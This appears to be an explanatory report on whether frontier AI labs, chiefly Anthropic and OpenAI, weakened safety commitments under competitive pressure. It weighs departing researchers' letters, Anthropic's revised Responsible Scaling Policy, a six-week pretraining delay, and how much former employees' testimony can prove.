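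Marks, who leads a team called Cognitive Oversight, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that existing methods could "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but that nobody could yet align such systems reliably. In the same thread, he said that commercial pressure keeps companies building. Between them, the two men confirmed the danger, the lack of a solution and the commercial pressure, but neither confirmed that Anthropic had skipped a safeguard because of that pressure.

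Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, and Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain why. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high" (Benton, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). He also vouched for the sincerity of Hubinger, his former manager, saying Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money.

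Benton's job put him in a better position than Coxon to judge whether safety research was getting enough resources. But he gave no figure and named no project that had lacked them. The closest figure is Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent of research compute for one week in July. Benton said his complaint wasn't about one particular company, and he thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had escaped an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

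### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, began by training models to operate computers, and quit about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* on 26 November 2026. The letter, whose web address contains the phrase "the paradox of competitive altruism", argues that people who believe their lab is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Each compromise that keeps it ahead then becomes easier to justify.

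This version of the charge does not depend on anyone being greedy. Zarkesh believes that Amodei is driven by "an immense care for the world" and that Anthropic hires altruistic people, but was disturbed by how hard it seemed to be to justify any decision that risked falling behind.

The letter gives three examples of the drift:

- Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.
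- It reversed a decision to drop zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI provider keeps no copies of a business customer's requests.
- It removed its commitment to pause progress on its own under certain conditions.

The change of strategy is the broadest of the three and the hardest to assign a date to, and the letter doesn't quote the documents or meetings in which it happened. The data-retention case is narrower. Keeping copies of requests would presumably make misuse easier to investigate, but companies with trade secrets may prefer a supplier that keeps nothing, so retention looks like a safety measure that customers didn't want. Zarkesh links to a news article about the decision but doesn't describe how Anthropic reached it. The removed commitment is the best documented, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

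The examples are public, so Zarkesh's inside knowledge matters mostly for interpreting them. Zarkesh also reports becoming more convinced of this view after leaving, through hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. Those conversations may have corrected a bias that Anthropic's staff share, or introduced a different one.

Zarkesh's larger claim in the letter is that Anthropic sped up the race in three ways: by advancing the frontier itself, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and by helping China through distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, so competitors can use a better Claude to improve their own models. All three effects are plausible, but the letter gives no estimate of their size.

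### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Coxon described Anthropic's reasoning as a belief that it must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. Amodei rejects that description. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's strategy a "Race to the Top," which he says means proving that careful practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

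Some of the reasoning Coxon described still remains. Amodei also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is an argument about who builds it.

The strategy can reduce danger only if several things are true. One is that other labs would build these systems nearly as fast without Anthropic. Suppose a hypothetical world would take six years to build a superhuman system without its most careful lab. The chance of disaster starts at 50 percent and falls by five points with each year of safety research, so it ends at 20 percent. If the careful lab joins, its good example lowers the starting figure to 40 percent, but the extra competition shortens the wait. If the wait falls to five years, the final risk is 15 percent, and the lab was right to join. If it falls to three years, the final risk is 25 percent, which is higher than if the lab had stayed out.

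Amodei accepts this tension, writing that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He doesn't say by how much, and nobody seems to have measured it. Evidence that rivals repeatedly started training runs earlier than planned in response to Anthropic's models would count heavily against his argument.

For the strategy to work, other labs must also follow Anthropic's example, and Anthropic has some evidence that they do. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, in 2023. This is consistent with the strategy, though both labs may already have been working on their frameworks. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports Zarkesh's objection that setting an example may do little without trust between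 the labs.

Even if the example does spread, a company may not need to be in the lead to set it. In a footnote, Amodei concedes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz (2026) responds to this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic runs two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety, and draws its competitors into both. If Anthropic could influence them nearly as well from second place, it would lose much of its reason for pushing the frontier.

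Another difficulty is that any lab can make the same argument about itself, and they can't all be the most trustworthy. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* says xAI was founded to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. Zarkesh adds that such a lab has an incentive to think badly of its rivals, because its excuse for racing gets weaker as they look better.

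OpenAI recently decided to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and are among the labs' most closely guarded numbers. Zarkesh calls this a "true olive branch", but concedes that OpenAI may favour a speed limit based on perplexity because it would benefit from one. If rivals keep making disclosures of this kind and Anthropic's opinion of them never improves, its distrust probably isn't based on evidence.

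A lab that leads for the sake of safety has to be willing to give up its lead when safety requires it. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and sometimes doesn't. Soares leaves open whether it is ever moral to build a dangerous technology more safely than the competition, but argues that anyone who tries has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

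### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was its best-known assurance that it would give up its lead over rivals if it had to. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, whose system of safety levels required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the commitment covered both development and deployment. Anthropic's changelog for the 2024 revision describes it as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

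Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with two lists. One contains the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do. The other contains stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry, though Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it provisionally defines as one that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor at that level can already make such an argument.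 Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind. Amodei's account suggests this is roughly the normal situation, since he says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest and when the old policy would have been most useful.

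Anthropic left it out on purpose. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". In its announcement, Anthropic also said that the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because models passed the quick biology tests but this did not prove they were dangerous, and slower laboratory trials finished only after stronger models had come out. It added that governments had moved slowly and that some of the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that called the strictest level of protection against theft "currently not possible".

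That last reason is less convincing than it sounds. A promise to stop when adequate safeguards aren't available matters most when they are hard to build, and if they prove impossible, the promise requires stopping. Anthropic has to argue that stopping while others continue would make the world more dangerous. That again raises the question of how much its own participation speeds everyone up, which has not been measured.

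The best evidence for the charge against Anthropic is that the company itself gave competition as a reason for weakening a written safety commitment. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. OpenAI had also loosened its commitments in April 2025 with its exception for models that a rival had already matched.

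Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders said Anthropic had broken its commitments. On the narrowest reading it hadn't, because it changed the rule before the rule would have forced it to stop. People who had trusted the company because of the promise could still reasonably feel cheated, since a commitment that the company can withdraw once it becomes hard to keep gave them little assurance.

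Anthropic also added a requirement that it publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, submit it to outside review. It set public safety goals and promised to grade its own progress, though it says these are not "hard commitments". In explaining them, it conceded that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, and that version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

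### The slowdown of autumn 2026

Nine months after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic delayed its next big training run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. Anthropic therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

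Anthropic could extend the six-week delay for its latest frontier model "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

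In a letter updated the day after the announcement, Zarkesh calls the delay and the transfers "meaningful unilateral sacrifices" and gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for them. They count against the idea that Anthropic will never risk falling behind. If its lead over the next American company is three months, a six-week delay is half of that lead. OpenAI had told reporters in September that it was already training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

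It is hard to check how much Anthropic gave up, though. News reports such as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) repeat Amodei's announcement, so they aren't a second source, and Zarkesh had left the company by then. Outsiders don't know whether the run would have been ready in November, or what Anthropic used the chips for in the meantime. The figure of 100 staff would be more informative alongside the number who stayed on capabilities work, and a transfer that ends in February would mean much less than a permanent one.

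The outside evaluators could answer some of these questions. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team from an organisation such as METR the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. By the end of November, he said, the company had begun working with such evaluators. If they can publish freely, they could confirm when the run was due to start and what Anthropic fixed before starting it.

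Version 3.0 of the policy didn't obviously require the delay, since Anthropic didn't say it had a clear lead or that its rivals were safer. Anthropic chose to do roughly what its old promise would have required, and it can choose differently next time. A company also loses less ground by delaying if its competitors slow down too, but Benton points out that companies that agree to hold back together currently risk antitrust liability, so for now each has to decide alone. If safety work is still behind schedule in January and a rival has just released something stronger, Anthropic will face the decision that Zarkesh thinks it finds hardest.

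## How much the word of people who left can prove

The day after he accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Jacob Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He was worried about what would happen later. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said.

That answer weakens his case against Anthropic but makes him easier to trust, because someone who only wanted to hurt the company would have kept it to himself. Much of the charge depends on witnesses like Coxon, because outsiders rarely see the budgets, test schedules and messages that could settle an argument. They have to decide how far to trust a former employee's word.

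How much a former researcher's word can prove depends partly on whether they were in a position to know and whether they stood to gain by speaking. It also depends on whether outsiders are hearing only from the dissatisfied, and whether a second witness knows anything that the first one didn't tell them.

### What each job lets a person see

Few people at a frontier lab are present when executives decide to launch a model, and the rest see only the part of the process that involves their own work.

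| Job | Sees directly | Usually learns from others |
|---|---|---|
| Team lead, such as Leike | The team's requests for compute and time, and the answers | Who got the compute instead, and why |
| Safety report writer, such as Robinson | Which results arrived late and which worries remained near the launch | How executives chose the date |
| Pretraining researcher, such as Coxon | How fast models are improving and how urgently managers want the next one | The testing just before release |
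| Chief technology officer, such as Murati | The argument over the date and who won it | The details of individual tests |

Leike was well placed to say that his team lacked compute, and Robinson was well placed to say that staff sprinted from launch to launch. Managers' reasons are harder for an employee to know. A researcher may know that managers refused two more weeks of testing but still have to guess whether they feared a rival's announcement, had promised a customer a date, or thought the completed tests were enough.

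Executives who left can best explain the reasons for a lab's decisions, but they also made those decisions. Mira Murati could testify about Altman's remarks on GPT-4 Turbo because he made them to her. But in one account of the GPT-4o launch, Murati told the safety teams that the date couldn't move, so whenever she talks about that week, she is also defending her own conduct or admitting fault.

Length of service matters too. Coxon had worked at OpenAI since 2023 and joined Anthropic only in May 2026, according to 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese commentary on New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left frontier labs. He had therefore spent about three years at OpenAI but only four months at Anthropic. Before he left, he looked at the abilities expected of the next models and realised he might be frightened of them. A pretraining researcher knows such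 expectations at first hand. They are relevant to how dangerous the models could become, but they don't show whether anyone has neglected safety work.

### What leavers gave up and what they gained

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their equity vests, or becomes theirs to keep. He left two months short of that and said he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He wasn't looking for a job at a rival either, since he was leaving the AI industry altogether, according to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026).

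Giving up money is good evidence that someone is sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right, because people also make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, which might gain if customers left Anthropic. But he probably wasn't trying to help OpenAI, because he attacked both companies and, if anything, was harder on OpenAI's staff, who he said hadn't absorbed what was at stake.

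Robinson's essay got a more cynical response. 爱范儿 quotes a social media user who wanted anyone leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, joked that Robinson had made enough money in AI to speak freely about it.

Disclosing whether departing researchers still hold shares in the company would be useful, though it wouldn't always help the cynics' case. A researcher who still holds shares loses money if the criticism hurts the company, which makes the criticism more believable. One who has sold everything has less to fear, which may explain why they waited so long to speak but doesn't make their account false.

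Staff who object while still working at a lab risk their jobs. In early 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", its plan for sexual content in ChatGPT, according to CNN (2026). She disputes the grounds for her firing.

Others who left had more to gain. By July 2026 Leike was working for Anthropic, which benefits when OpenAI looks careless. The Algorithmic Bridge notes that Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI and founded AI companies. Former lab staff have also set up independent auditing bodies such as AVERI, according to 不懂经, and auditors have a reason to say that labs shouldn't audit themselves. But someone who sincerely believed this would also be likely to become an auditor, so the career move does little to show whether they say it out of self-interest or conviction.

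Self-interest doesn't reliably predict what people say either. Sutskever had as much to gain as anyone from criticising OpenAI, yet he said when he left that he was confident in it. Joshua Achiam testified for OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit and left the company in July 2026. When it dismissed three safety researchers that October, he complained that it hadn't explained enough about the dismissals. According to 爱范儿, he thought safety staff shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information OpenAI was accusing the three of mishandling mattered a great deal. His criticism carries some extra weight because he was sympathetic to the company's side.

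Attention is another possible reward. In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport accuses some frontier labs of "doom trolling", or frightening the public for publicity. He compares Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI to an imaginary announcement from Ford that its trucks are bursting into flames. His argument works less well against people who leave the labs. A frightening report can make a lab's technology sound impressive, but the lab gains little when a departing researcher calls it irresponsible.

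Coxon also had no good reason to expect a huge audience. Leike's 2024 post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's resignation about 1 million in its first 48 hours, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon's passed 100 million within days. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) described him as "totally unaware of what was going to come".

Anyone who resigned after that could hope for the same treatment, so it is more reasonable to suspect Robinson, whose essay came out in October, of seeking publicity. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo does credit him with acknowledging that resigning from a lab and announcing it had become something of a cliché.

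### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who are happy with their lab's safety work rarely resign to say so. If 2,970 of a lab's 3,000 staff think it handles safety well, and ten of the other 30 leave and publish their reasons, the public reads ten alarming letters and hears nothing from the 2,970. The public might read the same ten letters if half the staff agreed with them.

Ten letters from departing researchers can't show what most employees think, so they are poor evidence about a whole company's culture. But one letter can be enough to establish that a lab launched a model before finishing a particular test, because whether the test was finished doesn't depend on what other employees think.

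Specific details therefore matter more than the number of letters. In June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the company's whistleblowers for giving so few details. It also said that most employees seemed content and that people still badly wanted to work there. That is a good reason not to assume the critics were typical, but many content employees would not have known how long the bioweapons tests took.

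The public seldom hears from leavers like Calvin French-Owen, who joined OpenAI as an engineer in May 2024 and left about a year later, without any personal drama, because he wanted a fresh start. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), he wrote that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading the company's critics. He said many people were developing safety systems, and he saw them concentrate on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm, help with bioweapons and hidden instructions that trick a model. Some colleagues worked on more theoretical dangers, such as AI systems that seek power, but from his viewpoint these were "not the focus".

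French-Owen's account supports OpenAI's claim that it takes safety seriously. It also supports the critics' claim that long-term research came second, at least during his year there. Both claims can be true because they concern different work. He added that OpenAI doesn't publish most of its safety work and should do more to get it out, so anyone who rates the company by its published safety research will tend to underestimate how much safety work it does.

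French-Owen's team built Codex, the company's coding agent, in seven weeks, which he called a "mad-dash sprint". He worked until 11 or midnight on most nights, and five of the team stayed up until 4 a.m. before the launch. More than a year later, Robinson also described the company as sprinting, but French-Owen was proud of the pace and had no complaint to support. French-Owen's account supports what Robinson said about the pace, but not about a lack of care, because a hard-working product team can still test a model properly.

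French-Owen has limits as a witness too. He called his experience a "little window" into a big company whose teams varied greatly, and he built products, so he would have seen less of the long-term research. He also thought he might go back, which gave him a reason to stay on good terms. But his account is a useful reminder that a departure doesn't always point to a scandal. He attributed about 70 percent of the exits by OpenAI's leaders to the company's rapid growth, which had changed nearly all their jobs within two or three years. That figure is a guess, and it covers leaders rather than safety researchers.

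### The July 2026 letter

Asking people who still work at the labs avoids part of the selection problem. On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported more than 1,100 signatures that day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and Nolan put the number above 1,300 by September.

The letter's signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need in order to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want a way to slow down AI systems that do AI research, in case the world ever needs one, but they don't ask any company to slow down now. "They don't want a pause," said Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's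 help*).

The letter's most relevant sentence describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories include Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Few people are better placed to know about that pressure. The letter doesn't accuse any lab of neglecting safety work because of it.

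Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, so their staff weren't rebelling by signing it and didn't risk much. The companies might find the letter convenient, because the signers blame the companies' speed on competition and ask a government to help. The 1,300 signatures show wide agreement with one short text, not 1,300 separate observations of how labs treat safety. OpenAI alone had more than 3,000 employees a year earlier, and nobody knows whether those who didn't sign disagreed, were too busy or never saw the letter.

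Some signatories added their own comments, which are more informative. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks "may fail to keep up with the pace of development". His worry is close to the charge, and it comes from someone who does safety work and hasn't left. But he was describing a future danger, and in the excerpt of his comment on the letter's website, he doesn't name any test or project that OpenAI had sacrificed.

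### Google DeepMind and Meta

No departing safety researcher from Google DeepMind or Meta appears to have made the charge the way Leike made it against OpenAI. Axios noted, however, that several AI researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety, usually after years of work. According to Fortune, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the technology's risks. That is different from accusing the company of putting products ahead of safety.

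The eight people New York Magazine interviewed had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and their reasons for leaving varied. Some feared losing control of AI. Others objected to work with the military, or thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. One had planned to stop taking part, resign and tell people, but had no idea what to do after that.

Many of the best-known researchers who left Google DeepMind in 2026 went to competitors. Fortune (2026) reported in June that researchers were moving to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, had founded Ineffable Intelligence. Researchers who join a competing lab are in a weak position to criticize their former employer for racing.

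The apparent lack of complaints from Google DeepMind staff is some evidence that products haven't badly damaged safety work there, since Google's employees aren't generally afraid to protest. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter urging them to resist pressure to loosen limits on military AI. The evidence is limited because a complaint about an unfinished test usually requires confidential information, while staff can object to a publicly known military contract without revealing a secret.

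In a June 2024 letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Exit agreements that put a leaver's equity at risk, like those OpenAI used, can also keep people from speaking out.

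A rough calculation shows why silence is weak evidence. Suppose a safety researcher who leaves a lab has a 10 percent chance of complaining publicly if the charge is true there, and a 5 percent chance if it is false. One complaint then doubles the odds that the charge is true. One silent exit lowers the odds by only about 5 percent, because silence is 90 percent likely if the charge is true and 95 percent likely if it is false. Ten silent exits would lower the odds by about 42 percent, or by less if all ten researchers had signed the same agreement.

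Silence from people who left would be stronger evidence if they were free to talk and usually did. It is also less informative at a lab with few safety researchers, because fewer of them can leave. The evidence is especially thin at Meta. Its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, signed the July letter, and Zhao wrote there that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Both are clearly worried about AI in general, but that doesn't show how Meta divides its effort between products and safety.

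### When a second statement counts

Many of the statements against the labs are similar, but the similarity makes them more convincing only if the people who made them got their information independently.

Statements from former employees prove more when they are independent, as an example with invented numbers shows. The odds that the charge is true of some lab start at 1 to 1. A former employee then makes a statement that is three times as likely if the charge is true as if it is false, which raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. If a second former employee, who saw different events and hasn't spoken to the first, makes an equally strong statement, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. But if the second is repeating the first, the odds stay near 3 to 1, no matter how many newspapers print both statements.

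Real cases are often in between. Suppose each employee would complain with a probability of 60 percent if the charge were true and 20 percent if it were false, and there is an even chance that the second employee just repeats the first. After the first complaint, the second is 80 percent likely if the charge is true and 60 percent likely if it is false. The second complaint therefore raises the odds that the charge is true from 3 to 1 to only 4 to 1.

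The 2024 and 2026 reports of a compute shortage at OpenAI may not be independent, because their anonymous sources may overlap. The Raine complaint and the two later lawsuits are closer to pure repetition, since they share a source. The claim that GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks took one week is much better supported, because someone defending the company confirmed it.

The Decoder describes a profile of Altman based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. That many interviews can contain far fewer independent accounts, because former colleagues talk to each other and read the same articles. Documents written at the time are better evidence, since later press coverage can't have influenced them.

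In the profile, Altman also says that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety. This independently supports his critics' claim that he and the safety researchers had different outlooks. But a chief executive can dislike one style of safety research and still fund another, so his remark doesn't show that products came first.

People can also share a mistake without copying each other. Staff at the same lab see the same forecasts and discuss them every day, so when Coxon's colleagues called his thread "broadly accurate", they may have been confirming a shared belief as much as a set of facts. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei disputes Coxon's description of Anthropic's strategy, so the blog post goes too far in concluding that the two men never disagreed about the facts, but they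 do seem to agree on the danger.

Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, was more clearly independent. Clark wrote that "for the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast", and was unsure of the answer, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Clark worked for a different company from Coxon and posted this a few hours before Coxon resigned, so the post can't have been a response to his thread. But Clark's worry was about the speed of AI development, and someone can share it while believing that OpenAI tests its models properly.
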